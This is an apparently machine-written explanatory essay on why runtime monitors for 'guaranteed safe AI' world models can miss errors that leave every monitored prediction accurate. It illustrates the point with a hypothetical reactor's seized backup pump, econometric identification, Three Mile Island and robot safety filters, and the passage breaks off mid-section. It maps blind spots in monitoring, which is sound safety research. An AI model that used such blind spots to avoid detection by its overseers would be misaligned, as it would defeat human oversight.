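# World-model errors that break a safety proof but leave every monitored prediction accurate

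## How can a safety proof fail while every prediction comes true?

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system, such as a power plant controller or an autonomous AI agent, has at most a stated probability of causing an unacceptable outcome. Engineers can't prove this about the physical world directly, so they prove it about a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. Because the model may be wrong, designers often add a runtime monitor, which compares observations during operation with the model's predictions and raises an alarm when they disagree.

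A monitor of this sort catches many modelling errors, but it cannot catch one that leaves every monitored prediction accurate. Such an error can still make the safety proof false. For example, a standby pump can rust solid while every gauge on the working pump reads as predicted. The world model is then wrong about the standby pump and the safety proof is false, but nothing in the plant's records gives a reason to doubt either.

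### World model, specification, verifier

The problem bears directly on "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches to AI safety named in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). These approaches share a world model, a safety specification that formally states which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable certificate that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be less than certain. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation qualifies, as do weaker guarantees, such as an estimate that converges on the right answer as computing time grows.

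A safety proof needs a world model because the interesting specifications concern outcomes. Without one, engineers can verify only facts about a controller's inputs and outputs, such as that it never sends a certain command. To verify that nobody gets hurt, they also need a model of how the controller's commands affect people.

The proof is therefore conditional. The verifier proves a statement of the form "if the world model is right, the probability of a violation is at most p". A computer can rigorously check that the bound follows from the model, but no theorem prover can establish that the model is right, because that is a claim about pumps, weather and people. Dalrymple and colleagues include the condition in their definition, and also require the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

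They also suggest how to adjust a safety guarantee for the chance that the model is wrong. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses actions from what it has observed. Suppose the verifier has proved a policy safe over n steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, that bound is about 0.90. The formula is fine, but someone has to supply ε, and they may be tempted to estimate it from how often the model has been right so far.

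Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the deployed system at runtime for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and disabling the system if any appear. Nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, so they also ask for a fallback, a separately verified safe mode that takes over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes much the same arrangement for machines with learned components, in which monitors check the assumptions behind the verification and the machine switches to a verified safe controller when necessary.

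Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, defends the design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts the critics' premise that "GSAI guarantees are about a model of the world." She answers in part that a model can be cautious, for example by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50, which can be true without being precise. Where the model still differs from the world, she relies on the monitor to detect that the data deviate from the predictions, after which the system falls back to a more conservative policy.

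Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, objected in a comment on Ammann's post that runtime monitoring, though an excellent idea, "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" He also thought it laughable to claim that cautious models could be both sound and informative enough to use. Ammann's support for monitoring is consistent with her position, because she claims a guarantee about a model and can also want a check on that model. Another reply from her side is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. But writing an assumption down does not test it, and the safety of the people living near the plant depends on whether the assumptions behind the guarantee are true. During operation, the main evidence that they are true is that no alarm has sounded.

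### How a monitor finds an error

The value of that evidence depends on how the monitor works. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor as a gambler who starts with one unit of money and, at every step, stakes all of it on the next observation, at odds that would give no expected profit if the model were right. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, if the model is right, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, so its false-alarm rate, the probability that it ever raises an alarm when the world model is right, is at most α, however long the run.

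The running example is an agent that walks along a line of cells. According to the model, a step goes the intended way with probability between 0.65 and 0.85. In reality, wind raises the probability to 0.95 for steps to the right. Consider a bet that multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.1 when a rightward step succeeds and by 0.4 when it fails. Under the most favourable probability the model allows, the expected multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, a slight loss. Under the real probability, it is 0.95 × 1.1 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1.065. Wealth then typically grows by 4 to 5 per cent with each rightward step. For α = 0.01, the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 100, which takes about a hundred such steps.

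The monitor succeeds here because each step the agent takes tests the false claim. In one of Ammann's examples, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the soft rubber and the ball, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. Nobody has certified how large the error of that approximation is, but a monitor could likewise detect it, since the robot tests the approximation whenever it hits the ball. Claims about how a standby pump will run are not tested this way while the pump is idle.

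### The plant

An invented reactor has a main cooling pump that fails with probability 0.01 a year. A backup pump should start when the main pump stops, but the main pump has never stopped, and nobody has ever run the backup. Sensors record the coolant temperature, the flow, and the current that the main pump's motor draws. The safety specification defines an accident as the core overheating and allows this with probability at most 0.0001 a year.

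The safety proof uses Model A, in which the backup pump starts with probability 0.999 when needed. An accident requires both pumps to fail, so its probability is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 a year, a tenth of what the specification allows. But the plant is actually in world B, where the backup has seized, so an accident happens whenever the main pump fails.

| | Model A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Main pump fails, per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
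| Backup starts when called | 0.999 | 0 |
| Accident, per year | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Temperature, flow and current until the main pump fails | as predicted | as predicted |

The true risk is a thousand times the figure in the proof and a hundred times the permitted limit. The arithmetic is correct and is ordinary safety engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues give the general rule that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, the combined rate is at most 1/n². Multiplying two moderately small numbers gives a very small one, but it also makes the result depend heavily on the backup's figure of 0.001. The daily readings from the main pump provide no information about that figure.

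Until the main pump fails, every reading has the same probability under Model A as in world B, so no bet that is fair under Model A can be profitable in world B. In this sense the two are observationally equivalent for this policy, these sensors and this period. The period may be long, since the probability that the main pump runs for ten years without failing is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

When the backup pump does fail to start, the monitor can detect the error in a single step. Model A gives that failure a probability of 0.001, so a fair bet on it can return 1,000 times the stake and take the gambler's wealth past the threshold of 100. But by then the core is heating up, and a fallback that relies on the backup pump for cooling can't help.

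### Hidden variables, unvisited states, untaken actions

The seized pump escapes the monitor for three reasons, and each of them defines a kind of error.

The error is about the condition of the backup's bearings, which is a latent variable, meaning that no sensor in the system measures it directly. Such errors are hard to keep out of safety work because the specification may refer to things that no instrument measures. Dalrymple and colleagues want to be able to define harm in terms of unobserved variables, even counterfactual ones such as how a group of wise people would have judged an outcome. They also point out that a perfect theory of physics would not tell anyone whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics do not determine. Similarly, Model A could describe the mechanics of pumps exactly and still be wrong about this pump.

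*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that when an AI system learns its own world model, a state description good enough to predict reward may leave out information that a safety constraint needs, such as whether a space is occupied or what another person intends. A monitor that shares sensors with the planner can fail along with it. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that better calibration of the model's probabilities cannot recover a hazard that the model cannot represent.

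The error also concerns a state the plant has never been in, with the main pump stopped and the backup called, so Model A's predictions for it are extrapolated from other conditions. Dangerous states are often unvisited because good operation avoids them. Ma and colleagues describe the same difficulty in research on self-driving cars, where safety-critical events make up a shrinking share of the data as traffic scenes grow more complex.

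The error also concerns an action nobody has taken, which is pressing the backup's start button. Records of ordinary operation show only what followed the actions that operators took. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes a related distinction between predicting what is likely to happen and working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. A model can predict well and still be no guide to the effects of such a change.

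Kurečka and colleagues call a world consistent with a model if the model's probabilities are right after every history that can occur. This definition doesn't cover actions the policy never takes. If the plant's policy never includes a test start, any history containing one has probability zero, so the world could still count as consistent with a model that is wrong about every test start. This is sensible for a monitor, which should not sound an alarm over events that never happen. It becomes a problem when someone changes the policy or relies on the proof to change it.

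The three kinds overlap, as the backup pump shows, but each can occur without the others. If coolant is seeping into groundwater that no sensor samples, while the plant is in its everyday state and the operators are doing what they always do, the error involves only a hidden variable. The model of a fully instrumented plant may still be wrong about how the pipes behave in an earthquake stronger than any the plant has been through. That error involves an unvisited state, but no hidden variable or new action. Or the operators may have a wrong model of what would happen if they halved the coolant flow on an ordinary day, which they could do but never have.

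Distinguishing the kinds of error matters most when someone proposes a remedy. Suppose the plant's owners, worried about hidden variables, fit a flow meter to the backup line. The meter reads zero both in Model A, where the backup is idle, and in world B, where it is idle and also seized. The two cases remain indistinguishable until the backup gets a command to start.

### Too little data, and a world that has visibly changed

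A shortage of data is one of two more familiar failures that can look similar from the control room. Kurečka and colleagues observe that a model learned from finitely many observations will almost certainly be slightly off, so an alarm that it is wrong adds no information. They therefore monitor a range of models, like the interval from 0.65 to 0.85 for the walking agent. More observations narrow such a range. If the main pump's true failure rate were 0.02 instead of 0.01, longer records, or records from more pumps of the same make, would eventually show it. But another quiet decade at the plant would provide no evidence to distinguish Model A from world B.

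A monitor can also lack data because of its design. Kurečka and colleagues show that monitors which reduce each observation to a single score can miss a systematic error that a monitor using other features of the same history would find. But no monitor could detect the seized backup before the main pump fails, because the readings up to then contain no information about it.

The other familiar failure occurs when the world changes in a way that a monitor can observe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a million safe miles behind it, whose safety record stops being a guide once human drivers grow used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. The new driving happens in front of the car's sensors, so a monitor that compares it with the model's predictions can detect the change. Other changes don't affect anything being monitored. The backup pump,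 for example, may have been sound when it was installed and seized three years later without altering any reading in the plant.

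## When do two world models make the same predictions?

Model A and world B are equivalent only for a particular policy, set of sensors and period, so a formal definition has to name all three. Two models M and M′ are observationally equivalent for a system's policy π, its set of sensors O and a recording period T if they give the same probability distribution over everything O records during T when the system follows π. The period can be a number of years, or it can end with an event, such as the first failure of the main pump.

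### Policy, sensors and period

A record is a sequence of readings and actions: o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on. Its probability under model M is the product of two brackets:

P(record) = [M(o₁) × M(o₂ | o₁, a₁) × …] × [π(a₁ | o₁) × π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) × …]

The first bracket gives the model's probability for each reading, given everything earlier in the record. The second gives the probability that the policy π takes each action. If π uses only what is in the record, the second bracket is the same under M and M′ and cancels. So M and M′ are equivalent exactly when their first brackets agree for every record that π can produce.

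An engineer can check whether M and M′ are equivalent under all policies by testing one policy that chooses at random among all the available actions. If M and M′ predict the same records under that policy, they do so under every other policy.

In the plant, Model A and world B are equivalent for the operators' ordinary policy and the three existing sensors until the main pump first fails. Changing the policy, the sensors or the period can end this equivalence. If the operators add a monthly test start of the backup pump, the flow sensor will show a rise at the first test with probability 0.999 under Model A and never in world B. A camera in the backup's bearing housing would show whether the metal is clean or rusted without anyone starting the pump. If the operators change neither the policy nor the sensors but extend the period past the main pump's first failure, the temperature readings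 will probably differ too, but only because an accident is already happening.

### The identified set

The identified set contains every model that the assumptions allow and that is observationally equivalent to the true model, M*. If 𝓜 is the collection of allowed models, these are the M in 𝓜 that give the same distribution over records as M* for π, O and T.

Suppose the plant's engineers are sure of everything in Model A except q, the probability that the backup starts. Then 𝓜 contains one model for each q between 0 and 1, and all of them are in the identified set until the main pump fails. The yearly probability of an accident is 0.01 × (1 − q), which ranges from 0 to 0.01 and meets the specification's limit of 0.0001 only if q is at least 0.99. The identified set therefore includes both models that meet the limit and models that exceed it.

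The idea comes from econometrics, where researchers try to infer how an economy works from its statistics. *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) defined a structure as a probability distribution for the latent variables and the relationships that connect them to the observed ones. Each structure generates one distribution of observations, but several structures can generate the same distribution. Even an unlimited sample would reveal only that distribution, and the paper concluded that "anything not implied in this distribution is not a possible object of statistical inference."

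Some relationships can remain unknown even when instruments measure every quantity of interest. For example, a researcher wants to find the slope of the line relating two quantities, using instruments whose errors are normally distributed and may be correlated. If the true quantities are also normally distributed, the data in effect consist of five numbers (two means, two variances and a covariance). Every possible slope fits these numbers, because correlated instrument errors can account for whatever the slope does not. If the true quantities are not normally distributed, the data generally determine the slope. The researcher's assumptions and instruments are the same in both cases, so whether the slope can be learned depends partly on how the true quantities are distributed.

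An engineer can also shrink the identified set by assuming more. If the plant's engineers restrict 𝓜 to models with q of at least 0.99, every model left in the identified set is safe, even though they have taken no new readings. Koopmans and Reiersol insisted that researchers choose their assumptions based on prior knowledge, and possibly for simplicity, but not to make the quantity of interest identifiable.

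### More data of the same kind

*Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) divides inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to their probability distribution, and the second from that distribution to the structure behind it. Sampling error arises in the first step and shrinks as observations accumulate. For example, if a pump's estimated failure rate is 0.01 per year, the standard error is about 0.01 with 100 pump-years of records and about 0.001 with 10,000.

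An equivalence error arises in the second step, so it would remain even if the engineers knew the distribution of records perfectly. Suppose an engineer thinks the odds are 20 to 1 that the backup is sound. To update those odds on a day's readings, she multiplies them by the ratio of the probabilities of those readings under Model A and world B. While the main pump runs, that ratio is exactly one, so after ten years of readings the odds are still 20 to 1. Records from a thousand other plants whose main pumps have never stopped wouldn't change the odds either.

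This makes it risky to treat a narrow confidence interval as a sign of a good model. The interval describes only the error in the first step, which may account for most of the error in the main pump's failure rate but accounts for none of the error in the backup's condition.

### Two theories of money

The best-known economic example concerns what happens when a government changes its policy. Sargent (1975), in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, compared two theories of how the money supply affects the economy. A stripped-down version shows how they can fit the same data. Let m be the money supply and y be output. The central bank follows a rule that sets this period's money supply at half of last period's, plus an unpredictable amount. The "money theory" is that output depends on the money supply in the last two periods:

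y(t) = m(t−1) − 0.5 × m(t−2) + noise

The "surprise theory" is that only unexpected money matters. The public knows the bank's rule and expects m(t−1) to be 0.5 × m(t−2), so the surprise is the difference between them:

y(t) = [m(t−1) − 0.5 × m(t−2)] + noise

The two theories give the same equation for output, so no amount of data can distinguish them as long as the bank keeps its rule. But suppose the bank changes the 0.5 in its rule to 0.9. Under the money theory, the coefficient in the output equation is still 0.5. Under the surprise theory, it becomes 0.9 because the public's expectations have changed.

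The theories also lead to opposite advice. Sargent's *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* gives the general version, which has more lags and lets the bank respond to past output. If the money theory still holds after the bank changes its rule, the bank can steady output by adjusting the money supply to recent conditions. If the surprise theory still holds instead, the public foresees every such adjustment, and no predictable rule steadies output better than another.

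Sargent and Salih Neftci looked for evidence in periods when American monetary policy changed. They found a break in 1965 and tested whether each theory's output equation stayed the same across it. They rejected stability for the money theory at a significance level of 0.002. For the surprise theory the level was 0.062, which narrowly missed the conventional 0.05 threshold for rejection. Data from 1919 to 1940, with a break after 1929, gave a similar pattern. Sargent called this evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular", which seems right because the surprise theory only narrowly avoided rejection. Still, no amount of data from a single policy could have provided this kind of evidence.

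In *What We Don't Know About the Monetary Transmission Mechanism*, Beyer and Farmer (2008) treated a standard model as the true economy and imagined an econometrician with an infinite supply of its data. Using a different economic theory, the econometrician could arrive at a rival model that fits the data equally well. In simple versions of the standard model, a central bank avoids fluctuations driven by self-fulfilling beliefs if it raises interest rates by more than one point for each extra point of expected inflation, whereas in simple versions of the rival it should raise them by less than one point.

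### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns which things occur together in ordinary operation. Doing concerns interventional predictions, or what would happen on average if someone imposed an action. Imagining concerns individual counterfactuals, such as whether a particular accident last March would still have happened if the operator had acted differently and all hidden conditions had stayed the same. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that almost any causal model has others that agree with it at one level but disagree at the next.

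Model A and world B agree about what is observed while the main pump runs ("seeing", in Pearl's terms) but disagree about the effects of interventions ("doing"). Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that, for learned world models, only added assumptions or interventions can connect these two levels. Kim calls predictions about other actions counterfactual, but Pearl would classify them as doing.

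Two models can make the same predictions under every policy available to the system, not just under one, and still disagree about interventions the system cannot carry out. Suppose the main pump both vibrates and leaks on half of all days and does neither on the other half, whatever the operators do. In one model the vibration causes the leak, and in the other the leak causes the vibration. Both models predict the same records under every policy the operators could follow, but they disagree about what would happen if a mechanic clamped the pump so that it could not vibrate. The first model predicts that the leak would stop, while the second predicts that the pump would still leak on half of all days.

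Two models can even make the same predictions about every intervention and still differ about what would have happened in individual cases. Suppose a technician fits single-use seals either dry or greased, and half fail either way. In the "defect" model, half the seals are bad and fail however they are fitted. In the "fit" model, half fail only when dry and the other half fail only when greased. Both models predict a failure rate of one half for dry seals and for greased seals, however many the technician tests. But if a particular seal failed when dry, grease would have saved it under the fit model and not under the defect model, and the technician can't check because a used seal can't be refitted.

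The difference doesn't affect how many seals fail next year under either method. But it matters if the safety specification depends on individual counterfactuals, for example by counting an injury as harm only if another action would have prevented it.

### Checking equivalence in a finite model

A computer can check exactly whether two models with finitely many states are equivalent. The simplest case is a deterministic automaton, a machine in which each input is either invalid or leads from the current state to exactly one next state. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, if an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two of its states, some sequence of inputs is valid from one and not from the other. If no sequence separates two states, they can be merged without changing which sequences the automaton allows.

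But the separating continuation may be long. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is invalid only if the column is already full. Two of the boards the paper shows have the same valid next moves, and the shortest continuation that separates them has four moves. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves fail to separate them. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a predictor that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a valid move in more than 99 per cent of states.

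Vafa and colleagues also prove that a predictor whose next-step predictions are right in every reachable state has recovered all the rules of the automaton. A predictor that is only nearly right may have recovered very little. The random predictor has no information about the board, yet it would score well under a monitor that checks only the next step. A model the team trained on New York taxi routes had a similar problem.

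World models usually involve chance, which makes them similar to hidden Markov chains. A hidden Markov chain moves among finitely many states with fixed probabilities and emits a reading in each, while an observer sees only the readings. Combining a finite world model with a finite-memory policy produces such a chain. Kiefer and Sistla (2015), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, draw on known linear algebra methods that decide in polynomial time whether two chains are equivalent. The computing time therefore grows no faster than some fixed power of the chains' size.

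The method works because comparing the two chains on a small set of records is enough to compare them on all records. Each possible record has some probability of being produced from each state of the two chains. If the chains have m states between them, these probabilities form a list of m numbers, and at most m such lists can be linearly independent. The algorithm starts from the empty record, extends the records it has kept by one reading at a time, and keeps a new record only if its list is not a linear combination of lists already kept. It ends with at most m records, each shorter than m readings. If the two chains give the same probability to each of these, they give the same probability to every record.

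For two 50-state models, the computer has to compare at most 100 records of at most 99 readings each. But a short record can still be rare. The record that separates Model A from world B contains little more than the main pump stopping and the coolant continuing to flow, and the plant may run for decades before its main pump stops. The algorithm also needs a written description of both models, so engineers can use it to compare Model A with a rival model they have thought of, but not with the plant itself.

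### Nearly equivalent models

Many pairs of models are nearly, but not exactly, equivalent. The usual measure of how far apart two models are is the total variation distance, δ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one recordable event, and it ranges from 0, when the models are equivalent, to 1, when some event is certain under one model and has probability zero under the other.

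Model A and world B are not quite equivalent over a full year, because the main pump may fail. The event whose probability differs most between them is "the main pump fails and cooling continues". It has probability 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999 under Model A and zero in world B, so the distance δ between them is 0.00999. Over ten years δ rises to about 0.0955. Any monitor's probability of raising an alarm is at most δ higher in world B than under Model A.

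A distance of one per cent is about a hundred times the yearly accident probability that the specification allows. The accident probabilities under Model A and in world B differ by 0.00999, which equals δ. When the accident is recordable, the error in its predicted probability is at most δ, but that is reassuring only if δ is small compared with the risk the specification permits.

A monitor watching a single system may be unable to tell two models apart even if it runs forever. Suppose a new machine passes its commissioning check with probability 0.9 under one model and 0.6 under another, and the models agree about every later reading. The models are not equivalent, but δ is 0.3, and no reading after the check helps to tell them apart. With a large fleet of such machines, an engineer could tell which model is right by counting how many passed.

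Kiefer and Sistla call two chains distinguishable if, for every ε > 0, some monitor can identify which chain produced a single run with error probability at most ε. They prove that this holds exactly when δ = 1 over an unlimited run, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm for checking it. For distinguishable chains, the error probability falls exponentially with the number of observations. In one of their examples, one chain emits the letter "a" slightly more than half the time and the other slightly less. Halving the gap between these frequencies roughly quadruples the number of observations needed for a given accuracy.

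It is easy to tell whether δ is 0 or 1, but harder to calculate the values in between. Kiefer and Sistla cite a proof that even approximating a distance equal to 2δ is NP-hard for a class of hidden Markov chains that eventually stop, so an efficient general method probably does not exist. Engineers can calculate δ by hand for a two-pump plant, but for a large world model they may only be able to bound it.

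### When equivalence is harmless

Predictive equivalence does no harm when the safety verdict is the same under every model in the identified set. In Koopmans and Reiersol's terms, the verdict is then identified even though the structure is not, so the engineers don't need to know which model is true.

Equivalent models always give a violation the same probability if the specification concerns only events that the sensors record, under the policy and within the period for which the models are equivalent. The probabilities can differ only if the specification depends on something the sensors don't record, on what happens later, or on what happens under another policy. They differ for model A and world B because the specification covers the whole year, including a time after the main pump has failed.

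Even outside that guaranteed case, a decision may need less than the full structure. *Identifying the Monetary Transmission Mechanism using Structural Breaks* (Beyer and Farmer, 2003) found that a change in a central bank's rule could not reveal how unemployment and inflation affect each other. But to choose its interest-rate policy, the bank only needs to know how unemployment and inflation respond, in combination, to the interest rate, and the change of rule can reveal that under the paper's assumptions.

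The plant's engineers could do something similar by fitting a better main pump. If it fails with probability 0.00005 a year, the yearly risk of an accident is at most 0.00005 whatever the state of the backup, so every model in the identified set meets the specification. The engineers would still know nothing about q, but they wouldn't need to for this policy. They would need to know q if the owners decided to stop the main pump for maintenance every summer and cool the reactor with the backup, because the yearly risk would then be about 1 − q, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

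## What if the model is wrong about something no sensor measures?

Corrosion thins the wall of one of the plant's coolant pipes by c millimetres a year. The sensors on this pipe record only the coolant's temperature, which the corrosion doesn't affect. The wall starts out 5 mm thicker than it needs to be. In the engineers' world model, c = 0.01, so the margin would last 500 years, and they can prove the pipe safe for the plant's forty-year life. If c is really 0.5, the margin will last ten years.

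### What the temperature reveals about the pipe

Engineers can calculate whether readings reveal a hidden quantity if the system is linear, which means that each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the present values. Let T be the temperature's deviation from its target, w the wall's thickness and c the yearly thinning, and suppose that half of any temperature deviation remains a year later:

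T(t+1) = 0.5 × T(t)

w(t+1) = w(t) − c(t)

c(t+1) = c(t)

The weights form a matrix A, and the row C = (1, 0, 0) picks out T as the reading. If the pipe starts in state x, the first three yearly readings are Cx, CAx and CA²x. The rows C, CA and CA² together make up the observability matrix:

| Row | T | w | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CA | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| CA² | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The readings determine the whole starting state only if this matrix has rank 3, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 1, because the second and third rows are multiples of the first. The columns for w and c contain only zeros, so the readings are the same however thick the wall is and however fast it thins. More years of data don't help, because every later row is a combination of the first three, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem.

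Every value of c is therefore in the identified set until the pipe bursts. The operators can't narrow the set by varying the heating. In a linear system, they can calculate the effect of a known input and subtract it, which leaves the readings they would have had without it. This makes the pipe a harder case than the seized backup pump, which a test start would expose. To narrow the set, someone has to measure the wall or something the wall affects.

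Even with full rank, c may be impossible to detect in practice. Suppose the wall affects the coolant slightly, so that each millimetre of thickness changes the next year's temperature by 0.0001 degrees. The rank rises to 3, and c is formally observable. But ten years of thinning at 0.5 mm a year would shift the temperature by less than 0.001 degrees, and a thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree won't show that before the pipe bursts.

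The engineers could at least account for their uncertainty with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a system's state, with a margin of error, from noisy readings. If they know the starting thickness exactly but know c only to within a standard deviation of 0.1 mm a year, the filter's standard deviation for the thickness will be 2 mm after twenty years, however many temperatures they record. A proof that used this spread would be much less reassuring than one that used the single figure of 0.01.

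### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure, as it should have, but then failed to close. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found in its October 1979 report that the indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators relied on the light and believed the valve had closed. Coolant escaped for more than two hours, and the core suffered severe damage.

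The valve's position was a latent variable. The light that seemed to measure it depended only on the command, so it would have been the same whether the valve was open or shut. A monitor that compared the light with a model's predictions of it would have found perfect agreement. In its summary of the accident, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy for the valve's position.

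Other instruments at Three Mile Island did carry information about the leak, so the accident was not a pure case of a hidden variable. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, where the pressure fell while the water level rose in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the pressure. The operators at Three Mile Island did not heed such signs. They worried that the system was filling with water and cut the emergency injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the injection alone, even with the valve stuck open. It also criticised their training, the written procedures, and a control room in which more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident.

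So either a better valve sensor or a better reading of the existing instruments might have prevented the accident. In the terms of the pipe example, the light contained no information about the valve, but the full set of instruments did. A monitor's designers need to ask whether their existing sensors contain information about the unmeasured variable, because a cleverer monitor can help only if they do.

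### A robot that cannot see heat

The pipe's engineers know that thickness is missing from their readings because they chose the state variables themselves. A latent world model learns its own state variables. It compresses observations such as camera images into a list of numbers inside the model, called the latent state, and learns to predict how those numbers change with a robot's actions. If the images don't show some quantity, the list may leave it out, and then the model's uncertainty estimates can't cover it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) calls this an unknown unknown and tests its effects on a robot arm.

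In their first task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from exceeding 72°C. The ordinary controller left the pan where it was. A safety filter could override the controller with a fallback policy, which the team had trained inside the world model. One version of the filter used only colour images, and another also used an infrared camera, which shows temperature as brightness. In 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time. The colour-only filter failed to lift the pan and prevent overheating in 85 per cent of trials.

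Although the camera-only filter intervened at a lower temperature on average than the filter with infrared, its fallback policy usually left the pan on the hotplate. The timing of its interventions also varied much more. In offline tests, its world model wrongly predicted overheating in about 15 per cent of all sequences, compared with 0.4 per cent for the model with infrared. In one example, it predicted overheating while the arm was lifting the pan away from the heat. Such errors probably explain why the fallback failed, since a policy trained in a model where lifting seems not to help is unlikely to learn to lift.

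To measure how much an observation reveals about safety, Kim and colleagues estimated its normalised mutual information with the safety label:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here Y is the label, "safe" or "unsafe", X is the observation, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if the observation removes none of the uncertainty about the label and 1 if it removes all of it. The team trained a simple classifier on the world model's encoding of each observation and used the classifier's errors to calculate a lower bound on this value, so a low score could also mean the classifier missed something.

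| Task and sensor | Normalised mutual information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared camera | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |

On the wax task, accuracy makes the colour camera look better than it is, because unsafe cases are rare. The camera's accuracy was 0.870, against 0.969 for infrared. But about nine in ten of the sequences in the team's offline wax tests were safe, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. The colour camera's balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe cases, was 0.626, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

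The wax task has what Kim and colleagues call an *estimation gap*: nobody can tell from the current observations whether the system is violating the constraint. The second task has a *prediction gap*, meaning that a violation is easy to see once it happens, but nobody can reliably predict it from the observations.

In this task the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and it had to avoid spilling more than five grains. The colour camera scores 0.962 in the table because spilled rice is easy to see, but it can't show whether the bottle is full. The team ran 50 trials with a full bottle and recorded the spill probability each model predicted for the action sequence that caused a spill. The camera-only model put this probability below 0.2 in more than half of the cases. The model that also used a touch sensor on the arm's finger did so once.

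Some of this is unavoidable. If half of all bottles are full and a camera can't tell which, the best forecast is that a tilt that would empty a full bottle has a one-half chance of causing a spill. Over a large mixed batch of bottles that forecast would be right, so a monitor that checked it against the record would find no error. But the forecast wouldn't help anyone decide whether to tip the next bottle.

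### What the repairs cost

For each gap, Kim and colleagues tried a repair in which the robot still used only its colour camera during operation. For the wax, they trained a world model to predict both colour and infrared images from colour images. Colour images still don't show temperature, and the normalised mutual information stayed low, at 0.15. But the model got much better at predicting the effects of actions, and with the new filter the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

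However, the filter that had infrared only during training lifted the pan too early and at unpredictable moments. It had learned a useful response to overheating, but it couldn't detect when the wax was close to overheating. The team counted the wax as overheated when its brightness in the infrared image passed 0.75. The filter with an infrared camera intervened at an average brightness of 0.695, with a standard deviation of 0.073. The filter that had infrared only during training intervened at an average of 0.522, with a standard deviation of 0.208.

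For the rice, the team made the controller more cautious without changing the world model. Using 50 pours that had ended in a spill, they set the threshold for switching to the fallback so that the controller would accept only about 12 per cent of such pours. The camera-only controller now had to switch whenever the predicted probability of a spill reached 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the controller with the touch sensor.

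With a full bottle, both controllers then spilled in 14 per cent of 50 trials, close to the target. With an empty bottle, the controller with touch allowed 60 per cent of the harmless pours, while the camera-only controller allowed 18 per cent. The camera-only robot was now almost as unlikely to tip an empty bottle as a full one, as one would expect of a robot that can't tell them apart.

Engineers at the plant can also use caution to make up for a missing measurement. If they were sure that c was at most 0.5, they could replace the pipe every nine years whatever its condition. But someone has to supply that bound. The threshold for the rice came from 50 real spills, and its guarantee assumes that future pours are statistically like the ones used to set it. Nobody can set a reactor's bound the same way, because that would require data from dozens of burst pipes.

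### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

In the cases so far, the readings lacked the needed information. A learned model can also predict its readings very accurately without representing the quantity that a safety specification needs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted the next position in solar systems it had not seen with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

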